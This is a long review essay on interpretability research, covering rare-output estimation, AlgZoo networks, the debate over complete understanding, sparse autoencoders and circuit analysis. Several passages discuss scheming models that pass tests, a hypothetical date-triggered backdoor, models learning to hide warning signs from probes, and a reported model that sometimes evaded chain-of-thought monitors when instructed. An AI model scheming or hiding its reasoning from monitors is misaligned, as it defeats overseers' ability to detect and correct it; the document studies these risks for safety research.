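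*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how bold the conjecture is. If the conjecture is true, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

ARC's returning director defends the idea in *Returning to ARC* by pointing to the history of mathematics and physics. When simulated billiard balls gather at one end of the table, or a search method works 99% of the time when it should work 1% of the time, people can nearly always work out why eventually. He thinks it very likely that the behaviour of neural networks has such explanations too. But he also needs the explanation to be not much harder to find than the behaviour was, so that if training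 can produce the behaviour, a similar automatic search can explain it. He puts the chance of that at less than 50%.

### Failures too rare to sample

Sampling is enough to measure an accuracy of 95%, but it is useless for estimating the rate of a failure that happens once in a billion inputs. Ten thousand samples will almost certainly contain no failures, so the estimated rate will be zero, as it would be if the failure happened once in a trillion inputs or never.

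Such failures can still matter. A model may receive far more inputs in use than it did in training, so a failure that never happened in training could happen regularly. The failure may also become more common as circumstances change, especially if somebody is deliberately looking for inputs that cause it.

*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose developers have a detector for catastrophic outputs, and they discover that it goes off only when three independent conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Finding this by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million. This method works only if the conditions really are independent. If they always occurred together,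 the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher, so the developers would have to be very sure of their claim about the structure.

In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) describes a case closer to what safety researchers fear, in which a model checks the date whenever it runs, behaves well until 2032 and then does something completely different. Testers could give it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might notice mistakes, such as the wrong name for the president. Hilton suggests that they randomly fill in the details they don't know, so that a tiny fraction of the newspapers will be convincing. They don't have to find a convincing one, because a good estimator would detect from the network's internals that the bad behaviour occurs when several checks all succeed, and would give it a probability above zero. The developers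 could then train the model to bring the estimate down. ARC wants to do the same for catastrophes in general, by training a model until its estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably small.

Somebody would still have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate its probability. When an audience member pointed out that real threats would involve long interactions rather than a single output, Hilton agreed. A usable method would have to handle a model that writes at length and runs other programs, which he said sounded "scarily ambitious".

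Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a harmless version of the problem in three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They used eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and jumbled Spanish words. Instead of a catastrophe, the rare event was a model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to measure how often it chose each token. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

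Two of their methods were forms of *importance sampling*, which draws inputs from an altered distribution where the rare output is more common and then corrects for the alteration. An input that is a thousand times as likely under the altered distribution counts a thousandth as much. One method changed the probability of each input token separately. The other made a series of small changes to a whole text, so it could account for tokens that mattered only in combination.

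The most successful method based on activations was *quadratic logit decomposition*. It records the activations in the model's final layer on many inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. Hilton compares this to seeing a red triangle and a blue circle, and adding a blue triangle and a red circle to the collection. With 65,536 inputs, the method covers about 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the two parts are independent.

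On average, both forms of importance sampling, which are black-box methods, were more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition, which was more accurate than ordinary sampling. Changing each token separately worked better on the smaller models, and changing whole texts worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens mattered more in the larger models. A simpler activation-based method, which fitted a bell curve to the model's scores, was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

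But this was a weak test of mechanistic understanding. Hilton admitted in his talk that the white-box/black-box division was a little arbitrary here. The importance sampling methods used gradients, which depend on the network's internals, while quadratic logit decomposition used only the last layer and ignored the computation before it.

ARC also has a theoretical reason to look for a better method than importance sampling, which has to find inputs that produce the rare output. For some functions, this is practically impossible. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, yet anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. The trigger for a model's bad behaviour could in theory be just as hard to find. When developers can find such inputs, training a model to lower an importance-sampling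 estimate is essentially adversarial training, which they already do.

The result may also depend on how researchers score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's measure of error can't handle estimates of exactly zero, which many methods sometimes returned, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in real use. They propose a measure that allows estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it.

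They also introduce a new method, which explores possible activations in stages, each a little closer to the ones that produce the rare output. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest existing method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophe might reasonably prefer overestimates. Both methods work with activations, so the advantage that black-box methods had in 2024 may not last. But both start from activations recorded on random inputs, and neither comes close to deducing the answer from the weights.

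### Success with untrained networks

Estimates made without samples have clearly beaten sampling in one setting, that of untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied simple networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. The versions that need the least compute track little more than each neuron's average activation. Those that use more compute also track how the activations vary together, and then *cumulants*, more complicated statistics that describe how the activations' distribution departs from a bell curve.

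In networks with 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling, because errors grow with depth. Wu and colleagues prove that their method beats sampling at any fixed depth if the layers are wide enough, at least for networks with a mathematically convenient kind of neuron.

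The method did especially well on rare events. On networks with four hidden layers, it used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Sampling with that much computation is worse than guessing zero once an event is rarer than about one in 5,695. The method was typically within 30% of the right answer for events 100 times rarer than that, and it outperformed all the alternatives until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

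This is what ARC would like to do for language models, but random weights are a much easier case. Training adds structure to a network, and an estimator has to find that structure before it can use it. Wu and colleagues think their method would need to treat the weights as partly structured and partly random, and would probably need a record of how training produced them. When they used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, this worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suspect this was because the network stopped being random as it learned.

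### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. ARC said the recent debate with the pragmatists prompted the release, and offered the networks as test cases for anyone with an ambitious vision of interpretability. ARC thinks the ambitious side has put too much effort into partly understanding extremely complex models, and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

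The networks that ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest, called the *second argmax*. They are *recurrent* networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. The smallest has two hidden neurons and ten weights. It reads only two numbers, so the second largest is the smaller one.

ARC understood this network well enough to write a perfect version of it by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. The network first reads one number, *a*. Its neurons can't have negative activations, so the first neuron stores *a* if *a* is positive, and the second stores −*a* if *a* is negative. The network then reads the other number, *b*, and updates both neurons. The first becomes *b* − *a* and the second becomes *a* − *b*, except that whichever is negative becomes zero. The network scores the first position by subtracting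 the second neuron from the first, and scores the second position by subtracting the first neuron from the second.

With the numbers 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, and 2 and 0 after the second. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly outputs the first position, where the 3 is. The same calculation gives the right answer for any two different numbers.

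The trained network does nearly the same thing with untidier weights. The difference between its two scores is always a positive multiple of *a* minus a positive multiple of *b*, but the multiples depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. In four of the regions, the network is right as long as the correct multiple is larger, even if the two are quite different. In the other two, the multiples have to be equal, and training made them equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore goes wrong only when the two numbers are extremely close relative to their size. ARC calculated what fraction of pairs this affects and got an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured. The calculation took a few steps, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

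ARC also has a stricter test, *surprise accounting*, for whether an explanation is complete. A fact with a one in two chance of being true carries one bit of surprise, and a fact with a one in 2,048 chance carries 11. ARC adds up the surprise of every fact the explanation relies on, then adds any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy given the explanation. It counts the network as fully understood if the total is no greater than the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The idea is that training has to make some unlikely things true of the weights, and a complete explanation shouldn't need any further coincidences.

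| What ARC checked in the smallest network | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which multiple was larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That the multiples were equal to one part in 2,048 in each of two regions | about 22 bits |
| Whatever remained surprising about the accuracy | about 0 bits |
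| Total | about 40 bits |

ARC thinks training plausibly supplied 40 bits of optimisation, since it probably had to make the multiples almost equal in those two regions. This is a reasonable judgement, but ARC didn't measure the amount, so the claim of full understanding isn't quite proven, even for a network with ten weights.

It also depended on checking every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps a network performs. For a much deeper network, an explanation of this kind would contain far more surprise than the weights could hold, and would take longer to produce than a good estimate from sampling.

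The next network that ARC describes has four hidden neurons and 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC noticed that parts of it were nearly mirror images of each other, which reduced the number of cases to check. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less understands the network, though it is less sure than before. ARC again improved on the network by hand, raising the accuracy to 99.99%.

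ARC got stuck on a network with 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, not counting the latest, and another stores how much the latest number exceeds it. Three others help work out what the largest number would be if one particular number were left out. This is useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-build a network that is right 99% of the time.

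But the hand-built network has 22 hidden neurons, while the trained one has only 16. ARC explained five of the 16, and most of the other 11 have denser connections and no obvious counterpart in the hand-built network. The five explanations are also approximate, and their errors grow as the neurons get more complicated. ARC had found a good way to solve the problem but hadn't learned how the trained network solves it, and couldn't deduce the 95.3%.

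ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does using the same amount of compute. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests creating many variants of the network by adding random noise to its weights, then averaging the squared error across them. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough.

Volunteers soon made some progress. One found that the activations of four neurons depend in a simple way on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that disabling almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so a complete explanation has to cover the difficult ones too. But they learned much of this by watching the network run, and had not used it to deduce an estimate from the weights. *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026), the abstract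 of an August 2026 talk, reports no solution either. Hilton recommends competing with sampling as a "practical intermediate target" toward complete understanding, and says that even this can be surprisingly difficult.

Large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so ARC considers fully understanding the AlgZoo networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model. If that is right, the ambitious goal is a very long way off, since the largest models have billions of times as many weights as the network ARC could not fully understand. The result is less discouraging for narrower goals. A method that improved estimates of rare failures could make models safer without meeting the standard of surprise accounting, and ARC says it now cares more about such uses than about understanding for its own sake.

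## Why aim at complete understanding

ARC has not managed to explain a network with 432 weights completely, so anyone who hopes to do this for a language model needs a good reason to keep trying. Gao gives two in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, and a commenter who agrees with him adds an argument about the limits of the alternatives. Together they make a case with four premises:

1. A model's behaviour often can't settle which of several important hypotheses about it is true, such as whether it is honest or scheming.
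2. Future AI systems will differ from today's, and a safeguard is more likely to keep working, or to give warning before it fails, if people understand why it works.
3. Methods that find a warning sign and then optimise against it can only help so much, because the pressure can teach models to hide the sign.
4. Deep understanding could help more, because developers could correct the causes of bad behaviour.

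None of these premises is specifically about complete understanding. They could all be true and still justify only a much better understanding than people have now, so it matters how much understanding each one justifies.

### Telling an honest model from a scheming one

A model is *scheming* when it appears to comply with its developers while covertly pursuing aims they do not want. A model that schemes well therefore looks honest in tests.

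Running more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose an honest model passes every test and a scheming one passes each test with probability *q*. Each pass multiplies the odds that the model is scheming by *q*. If *q* is 0.9 and the tests are independent, fifty passes cut those odds by a factor of about 200. But if the schemer recognises every test, *q* is 1, and the odds stay the same however many tests the model passes.

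Gao compares this to two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add *print statements*, which display a few chosen values as the program runs. Each run provides only a few bits of information, and the resulting picture can be confusing or wrong. A *debugger* lets the programmer stop the program and inspect anything in it. According to Gao, people who start using a debugger suddenly notice many false assumptions they had been making. He hopes mechanistic understanding would do the same for people who study AI.

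One objection is that researchers can do much more than watch a model take tests. Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) lists several other black-box methods: questioning many copies of a model separately to look for inconsistencies, editing its chain of thought so that it seems to have concluded it isn't in a test, training it to be more forthcoming, and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. Any of these could bring *q* below 1.

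Charbel-Raphaël (2023) made the same objection more forcefully in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, predicting that if DeepMind announced it had discovered deception in a language model, it would far more likely have used ordinary prompting than interpretability alone. The team's later investigation of Gemini and the shutdown script fits this prediction, since the researchers only had to read the chain of thought and change the prompt.

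Looking inside models has helped in other cases. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described a contest to find a hidden goal that Anthropic's researchers had trained into a model. Most teams found the goal, but one of the teams allowed to use a sparse autoencoder won so quickly that its member in New York had finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast started work. The contest was easier than a real investigation would be. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that the teams had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to an elaborate text search.

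A commenter under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suspected that such experiments make black-box methods look better than they are. Nobody has worked very hard to shape the experimental models' statements about themselves, whereas companies take great care to make their commercial models sound friendly, so a commercial model's outputs may reveal less than its internals do. Another participant replied that AI control research already allows for this by assuming that methods like Nanda's fail and relying on what the AI cannot do.

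A dangerous model may also contain no deceptive thoughts to find. Charbel-Raphaël quotes a warning from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for what it would do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so. It may behave well under supervision because that is a good general strategy for achieving its goals, in which case a probe for deceptive thoughts would find none. To detect the danger, researchers would have to work out what the model would do in a situation it has never encountered. That is a much better reason to want nearly complete understanding than the debugger comparison, because programmers routinely fix bugs in programs they mostly don't understand.

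### Safeguards for systems that do not exist yet

Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. He compares poorly understood safety methods to fixing software by changing vaguely relevant settings until it works again. The fix may hold for years or fail at the next update, and the person who made it can't tell which. Someone who knows why a method works has a better idea of which changes would break it. Gao adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point, and their users are just hoping they last long enough. Anthropic similarly thinks that understanding a model's cognition could help predict how the model will behave on inputs unlike its training data.

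Chain-of-thought monitoring is a good example. Nanda thinks that for tasks at the limit of its ability, a model probably has to write down some of its intermediate steps, so reading them can be informative. This safeguard would therefore weaken if models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how several safety experts were alarmed that OpenAI had used *looped Transformers*, networks that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly, in its model GPT-6 Astra. They were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, the forecaster who had objected to Ngo's "marginalist" label, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

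The experts could foresee this problem because they knew roughly why the safeguard worked. They didn't need to know any of Astra's circuits, so the example supports Gao's point about understanding but not his case for completeness.

The main objection is that knowledge of today's networks may not apply to future ones either. In an appendix to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says that people who expect a radically different kind of AI should be less excited about nearly all empirical safety work, including the ambitious kind. The team concedes that such people might reasonably prefer more basic science, but it finds it hard to tell in advance which findings will carry over, and says that much interpretability work does not. It suggests working on topics that have stayed relevant for years across different architectures, such as superposition. It also expects that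 if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will resemble current language models, which would make trying hard to understand the latest models a fairly safe strategy.

Charbel-Raphaël doubts that interpretability is much use for prediction. One example is *induction heads*, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text. Researchers had hoped that studying them would help explain how models suddenly gain abilities during training. But people could detect this gain without interpretability, by measuring the model's errors and asking it to copy random sequences. Interpretability added only that the gain coincided with the appearance of induction heads. Charbel-Raphaël makes the same complaint about *grokking*, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule, because researchers explained it only after they had seen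 it happen.

These examples count against using interpretability to forecast what future models will be able to do. Gao has the narrower aim of learning what a safeguard depends on, so that people can check whether a new system still provides it. After-the-fact explanations can be enough for that.

One of the DeepMind team's results is more awkward for Gao. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few readable SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, because people could see what it relied on. This turned out to be mostly false. Gao could correctly answer that having a readable label for a feature is far from understanding it, but this also means that nobody has yet properly tested his claim on a large model.

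### Optimising against a warning sign

The commenter who supports Gao observes that many pragmatic methods end up finding a signal and optimising against it. For instance, developers might change a model until a probe no longer detects deception. The model could have become honest, or it could still be deceiving in a way that the probe misses. Optimising against the signal therefore encourages models to hide what it measures, which limits how much safety it can provide. Charbel-Raphaël cites a line on this from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

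The limit depends on how developers use the signal. They can *train against* it by including it in the score that training optimizes, so that every adjustment of the weights pushes the signal down. Or they can train the model in several ways without the signal, then use it to choose the best version. The commenter prefers the second approach because it should make the hiding happen more slowly. Choosing the best of eight versions exerts very little pressure compared with the many adjustments in a training run.

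Suppose that out of 100 possible training runs, 60 would produce an aligned model, 30 a misaligned model with visible warning signs, and 10 a misaligned model with no visible signs. If developers discard every model with warning signs and start again, the model they end up with has a 60 in 70 chance of being aligned, or about 86%. If they instead train against the signs, and this only teaches the 30 models to hide them, none of the 100 models will show any signs, and the chance that the developers' model is aligned will be 60%, the same as without testing.

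Anthropic's Bumpers plan relies on the more favourable case. Developers look for signs of misalignment in many ways, return to an earlier stage of training if they find substantial ones, and repeat this until the signs stop. Anthropic hypothesizes, but says it isn't certain, that this will probably take a reasonably small number of attempts and that the resulting model will very likely be aligned. The plan works well if hidden misalignment is rare initially and repeated attempts don't make it more common. Someone who thinks models can easily learn to hide misalignment will expect the opposite.

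In September 2026, OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model's *monitorability*, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading its chain of thought, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's more detailed safety documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had already co-written a paper in 2025 that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

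This doesn't prove the commenter's argument. OpenAI gives no cause for the decline and says it has worked to preserve monitorability. Pressure during training could be responsible, but so could the model's greater general ability or a change in its design. OpenAI also stresses that the evidence comes largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors, and that it found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text.

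OpenAI believes that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But if those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could reflect Astra's lower monitorability. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to check a model's alignment beyond its chain of thought. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in January, arguing that a model's explanations of itself do not reliably describe what it does. Both conclusions favour examining internals, but a method that gives only partial understanding would also provide a separate check if developers kept it out of training.

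### Correcting the cause

The commenter under Gao's post thinks ambitious interpretability should have a much higher limit. It might be harder for a model to hide from, even if developers used it in the same way as other signals. Developers could also use it in a better way, by finding out what had gone wrong and correcting the cause.

Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes one version of this hope. Goodfire wants to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. The company develops interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. It thinks many attempts to use interpretability in training fail because they work against what the data teaches the model. Its approach is meant to avoid this conflict, and avoiding it could also reduce the pressure to hide.

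Researchers have already managed something like this on a small scale. In a project that the DeepMind team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried, without changing the data, to stop the model from learning the cue. Several methods failed, but they succeeded when they disabled, during training, the parts of the model's activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept. This method could prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers had to identify the concept, but not understand the rest of the model.

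In a 2023 post, Charbel-Raphaël questions whether bad behaviour has a root cause that anyone could find, and argues against *enumerative safety*, the idea that researchers could list all of a model's features and inspect them for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might mean that the model is dangerous, or only that it can recognise a gun. A model's awareness of its situation probably includes knowing the date and what its users need, and removing those features would make it less useful. Charbel-Raphaël compares features to atoms, since knowing which atoms make up an object tells us little about how dangerous it is. A model can also rely on something outside the network, such as a recipe book that it follows, and a description of the network alone would then not explain what the model does.

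Charbel-Raphaël considers Olah's plan the same idea with circuits in place of features. This is a little unfair, since the danger is in how features combine, and circuits are meant to show that. But the objection does show that a complete list of parts could still leave people unable to say whether a model is safe. Charbel-Raphaël is more hopeful about *retargeting the search*, which would mean finding where a system represents its goal and replacing that goal with a better one, partly because it wouldn't require reverse-engineering the whole model first.

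### Whether other methods would do better

Nanda once published a list of 20 *theories of impact*, or ways interpretability research might do good. In a later post, Charbel-Raphaël rejects most of them, arguing that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. Charbel-Raphaël also argues that people expect interpretability to serve too many purposes at once, and that they would make more progress by pursuing each purpose separately with the best method for it.

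The post's other general worry is that successful interpretability could do harm. If researchers could rewrite a large language model as an ordinary, well-organised program, they would find the model much easier to improve, and so might an AI system trying to improve itself. This objection applies to complete understanding in particular, since a probe or a rough explanation would reveal far less about how the model works.

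Ngo strongly disagreed in a reply to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought the post reasoned about new science in the wrong way, because people seldom foresee the uses of a breakthrough. He considered interpretability clearly the best bet for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and thought this was enough to recommend it. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on it.

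Interpretability may still be useful even if Charbel-Raphaël is right that another method is better for each purpose. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they fail in the same cases. A mediocre method that examines the model's internals may be worth adding to several good methods that all rely on the model's outputs, because it may fail in different cases.

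### How much understanding would be enough

Nanda accepts this argument, and combining methods is the main recommendation of his post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. The post criticises his earlier view that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. That view rested on the idea that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. Nanda thinks this reasoning holds black-box methods to a stricter standard than interpretability. Interpretability tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answer to check an explanation against. A capable model might also learn to organise its internals in ways those tools can't read.

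Nanda's most important point is that it is hard to show a model isn't deceptive. Evidence of deception is informative, but researchers who find none may have missed it, and nobody can say whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to be sure. Even 0.1% of a trillion weights is a billion, which is more than many complete language models have. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect current research to achieve that for superintelligent systems by any method. He is less sure what would happen if large numbers of AI researchers worked on the problem.

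One commenter replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could build a new model from that part and leave out the rest. Any deception in the missing 0.1% would be gone, and if the new model were capable enough, they could use it to do research or supervise other systems. Another participant agreed in principle but said that existing explanations captured more like 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A third worried that unwanted behaviour could survive in the part people thought they understood, because a reconstruction can copy details of the original that nobody has explained.

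Nanda still thinks understanding makes people safer. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium one. He no longer thinks it can guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he doesn't think anything else can either. He compares such a guarantee to a promise that a particular person will never betray anyone.

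Both sides compare the field to biology but draw different lessons. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and can inspect every part. It adds that biologists are undaunted by their task, so AI researchers should be at least as ambitious. Nanda points out that biologists have achieved a great deal even though their subject may be too complex to ever understand fully.

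### From valuable to required

The four premises make a good case that understanding is valuable. To show that complete understanding is required, each one needs an extra assumption.

| Premise | What partial understanding can already offer | What would make complete understanding necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour can't separate an honest model from a schemer | Evidence that a particular model is misaligned | Developers must be nearly certain that a model is *not* scheming |
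| Understood safeguards last longer or give warning | Knowledge of what a safeguard depends on | A safeguard could depend on any part of the network |
| Models can learn to hide a warning sign | Extra checks that developers keep out of training | Bad behaviour will move into whatever people don't understand |
| Developers can correct causes | Corrections to causes that someone has found | The causes are spread across the whole network, or any one that remains could be disastrous |

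The case for the ambitious approach relies most on the assumption about hidden behaviour. If training reliably pushed misbehaviour into the parts of a network that nobody understood, improving an explanation from 90% to 99% might only move the misbehaviour into the remaining 1%, and researchers would need a nearly complete explanation. Nobody has shown that training does this. The decline in Astra's monitorability is consistent with it, but also with several less worrying explanations.

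The need for near-certainty is a different kind of assumption, because it depends on how much risk people should accept and what other safeguards they have. Someone could agree with all of Gao's reasons and still settle for several partial safeguards, as Nanda does, if they thought those would reduce the risk enough.

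## How far ambitious interpretability has got

Even if safety requires nearly complete understanding of a model, researchers may not be able to reach it. Since 2022, they have explained small pieces of model behaviour in increasing detail, most thoroughly in models they built to be easy to interpret. They can also identify some of what the largest models compute, but they know much less about how those models compute it.

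### A circuit of 26 attention heads

Most language models are *transformers*, whose layers have two parts. *Attention heads* move information from earlier words to later ones. An *MLP* (multilayer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons, then processes the information at each word separately. Both parts read from the *residual stream*, a list of numbers for each word, and update it by adding their results.

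In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, predicts the next word after a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*, and the model gave it a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such prompts.

The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. If this reduced Mary's lead over John, the head mattered, and they then looked for earlier heads that influenced it. They found 26 heads in seven groups. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has already appeared. *S-inhibition heads* use this information to steer the *name mover heads* away from John, and the name mover heads copy the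 remaining name into the answer.

To test the circuit, they fixed every head outside it at that head's average activation. On average, the full model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the wrong one. The circuit alone came within 0.46 of that margin, achieving 87% of the model's performance.

Harder tests went less well. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the right name's lead shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They suspected this self-repair came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part. They also found heads that consistently lowered the right name's score, perhaps to make the model less confident when it was wrong.

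A complete circuit should behave like the full model even after researchers disable the same heads in both. If *F* is the average lead, *C* the circuit, *M* the model and *K* a set of heads to disable, then

|*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

should be small for every possible *K*. There are about 67 million ways to choose a set from 26 heads, so the researchers could check only a sample. The difference was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets that gave a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original lead.

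They also didn't try to explain the MLPs. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them except the first left the model unable to do the task. So the explanation was missing a necessary part of the computation.

The circuit did help them predict a mistake. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, they guessed that repeating both names would cause errors. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. Mentioning John again instead had no such effect. They admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

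Researchers still test new methods on the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because success is easy to score and people can compare new findings with the known circuit.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attention heads and neurons are awkward units for an explanation, because superposition gives many of them several unrelated jobs. Researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide better ones. To train one, they record a model's activations on a large amount of text and adjust the SAE to minimise

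‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₙ|)

where *x* is a set of activations, *x̂* is the SAE's rebuilt version of it and each *f* is the strength of a feature. The first term measures how inaccurate the rebuilt version is, the second grows when many features are active at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the strongest few features.

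The method scaled to commercial models. In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. To measure how much their SAE missed, OpenAI's researchers, led by Gao, replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them. GPT-4's predictions became about as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

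In 2025, two groups tested whether SAEs were useful for practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training data. An ordinary probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data, and one using about 20 features fitted it well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests.

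Researchers at Stanford compared SAEs with simpler methods in a benchmark called AxBench, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models. One test was to detect whether a text involved a given concept, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting average activations, much as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, scored about 0.94, while SAEs scored about 0.70. The other test was to make a model write about a concept. Asking the model scored about 0.89 out of 2, while steering it with SAE features scored about 0.17.

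Some of the gap came from choosing the wrong features. The benchmark's main SAE method chose them using automatically written labels. Using labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept raised detection to about 0.92 but hardly changed steering. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later argued that the features that respond to a concept are often not the ones that make a model write about it. When they chose features for their effect on the output, steering became two to three times as effective, which made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

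Kenny Peng and colleagues also defended SAEs, arguing that they are better for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for than for acting on known ones. Both DeepMind's test and AxBench started with a known concept, which favours the simpler methods. This is a good reason to keep using SAEs for exploration. It gives less support to the ambitious goal, because a list of interesting features that leaves much of the network unexplained is far from an account of the whole.

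### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers use SAEs to try to untangle a network after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead made networks less tangled during training. After every update, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with a *dense* network, in which nearly all the weights are nonzero, and gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

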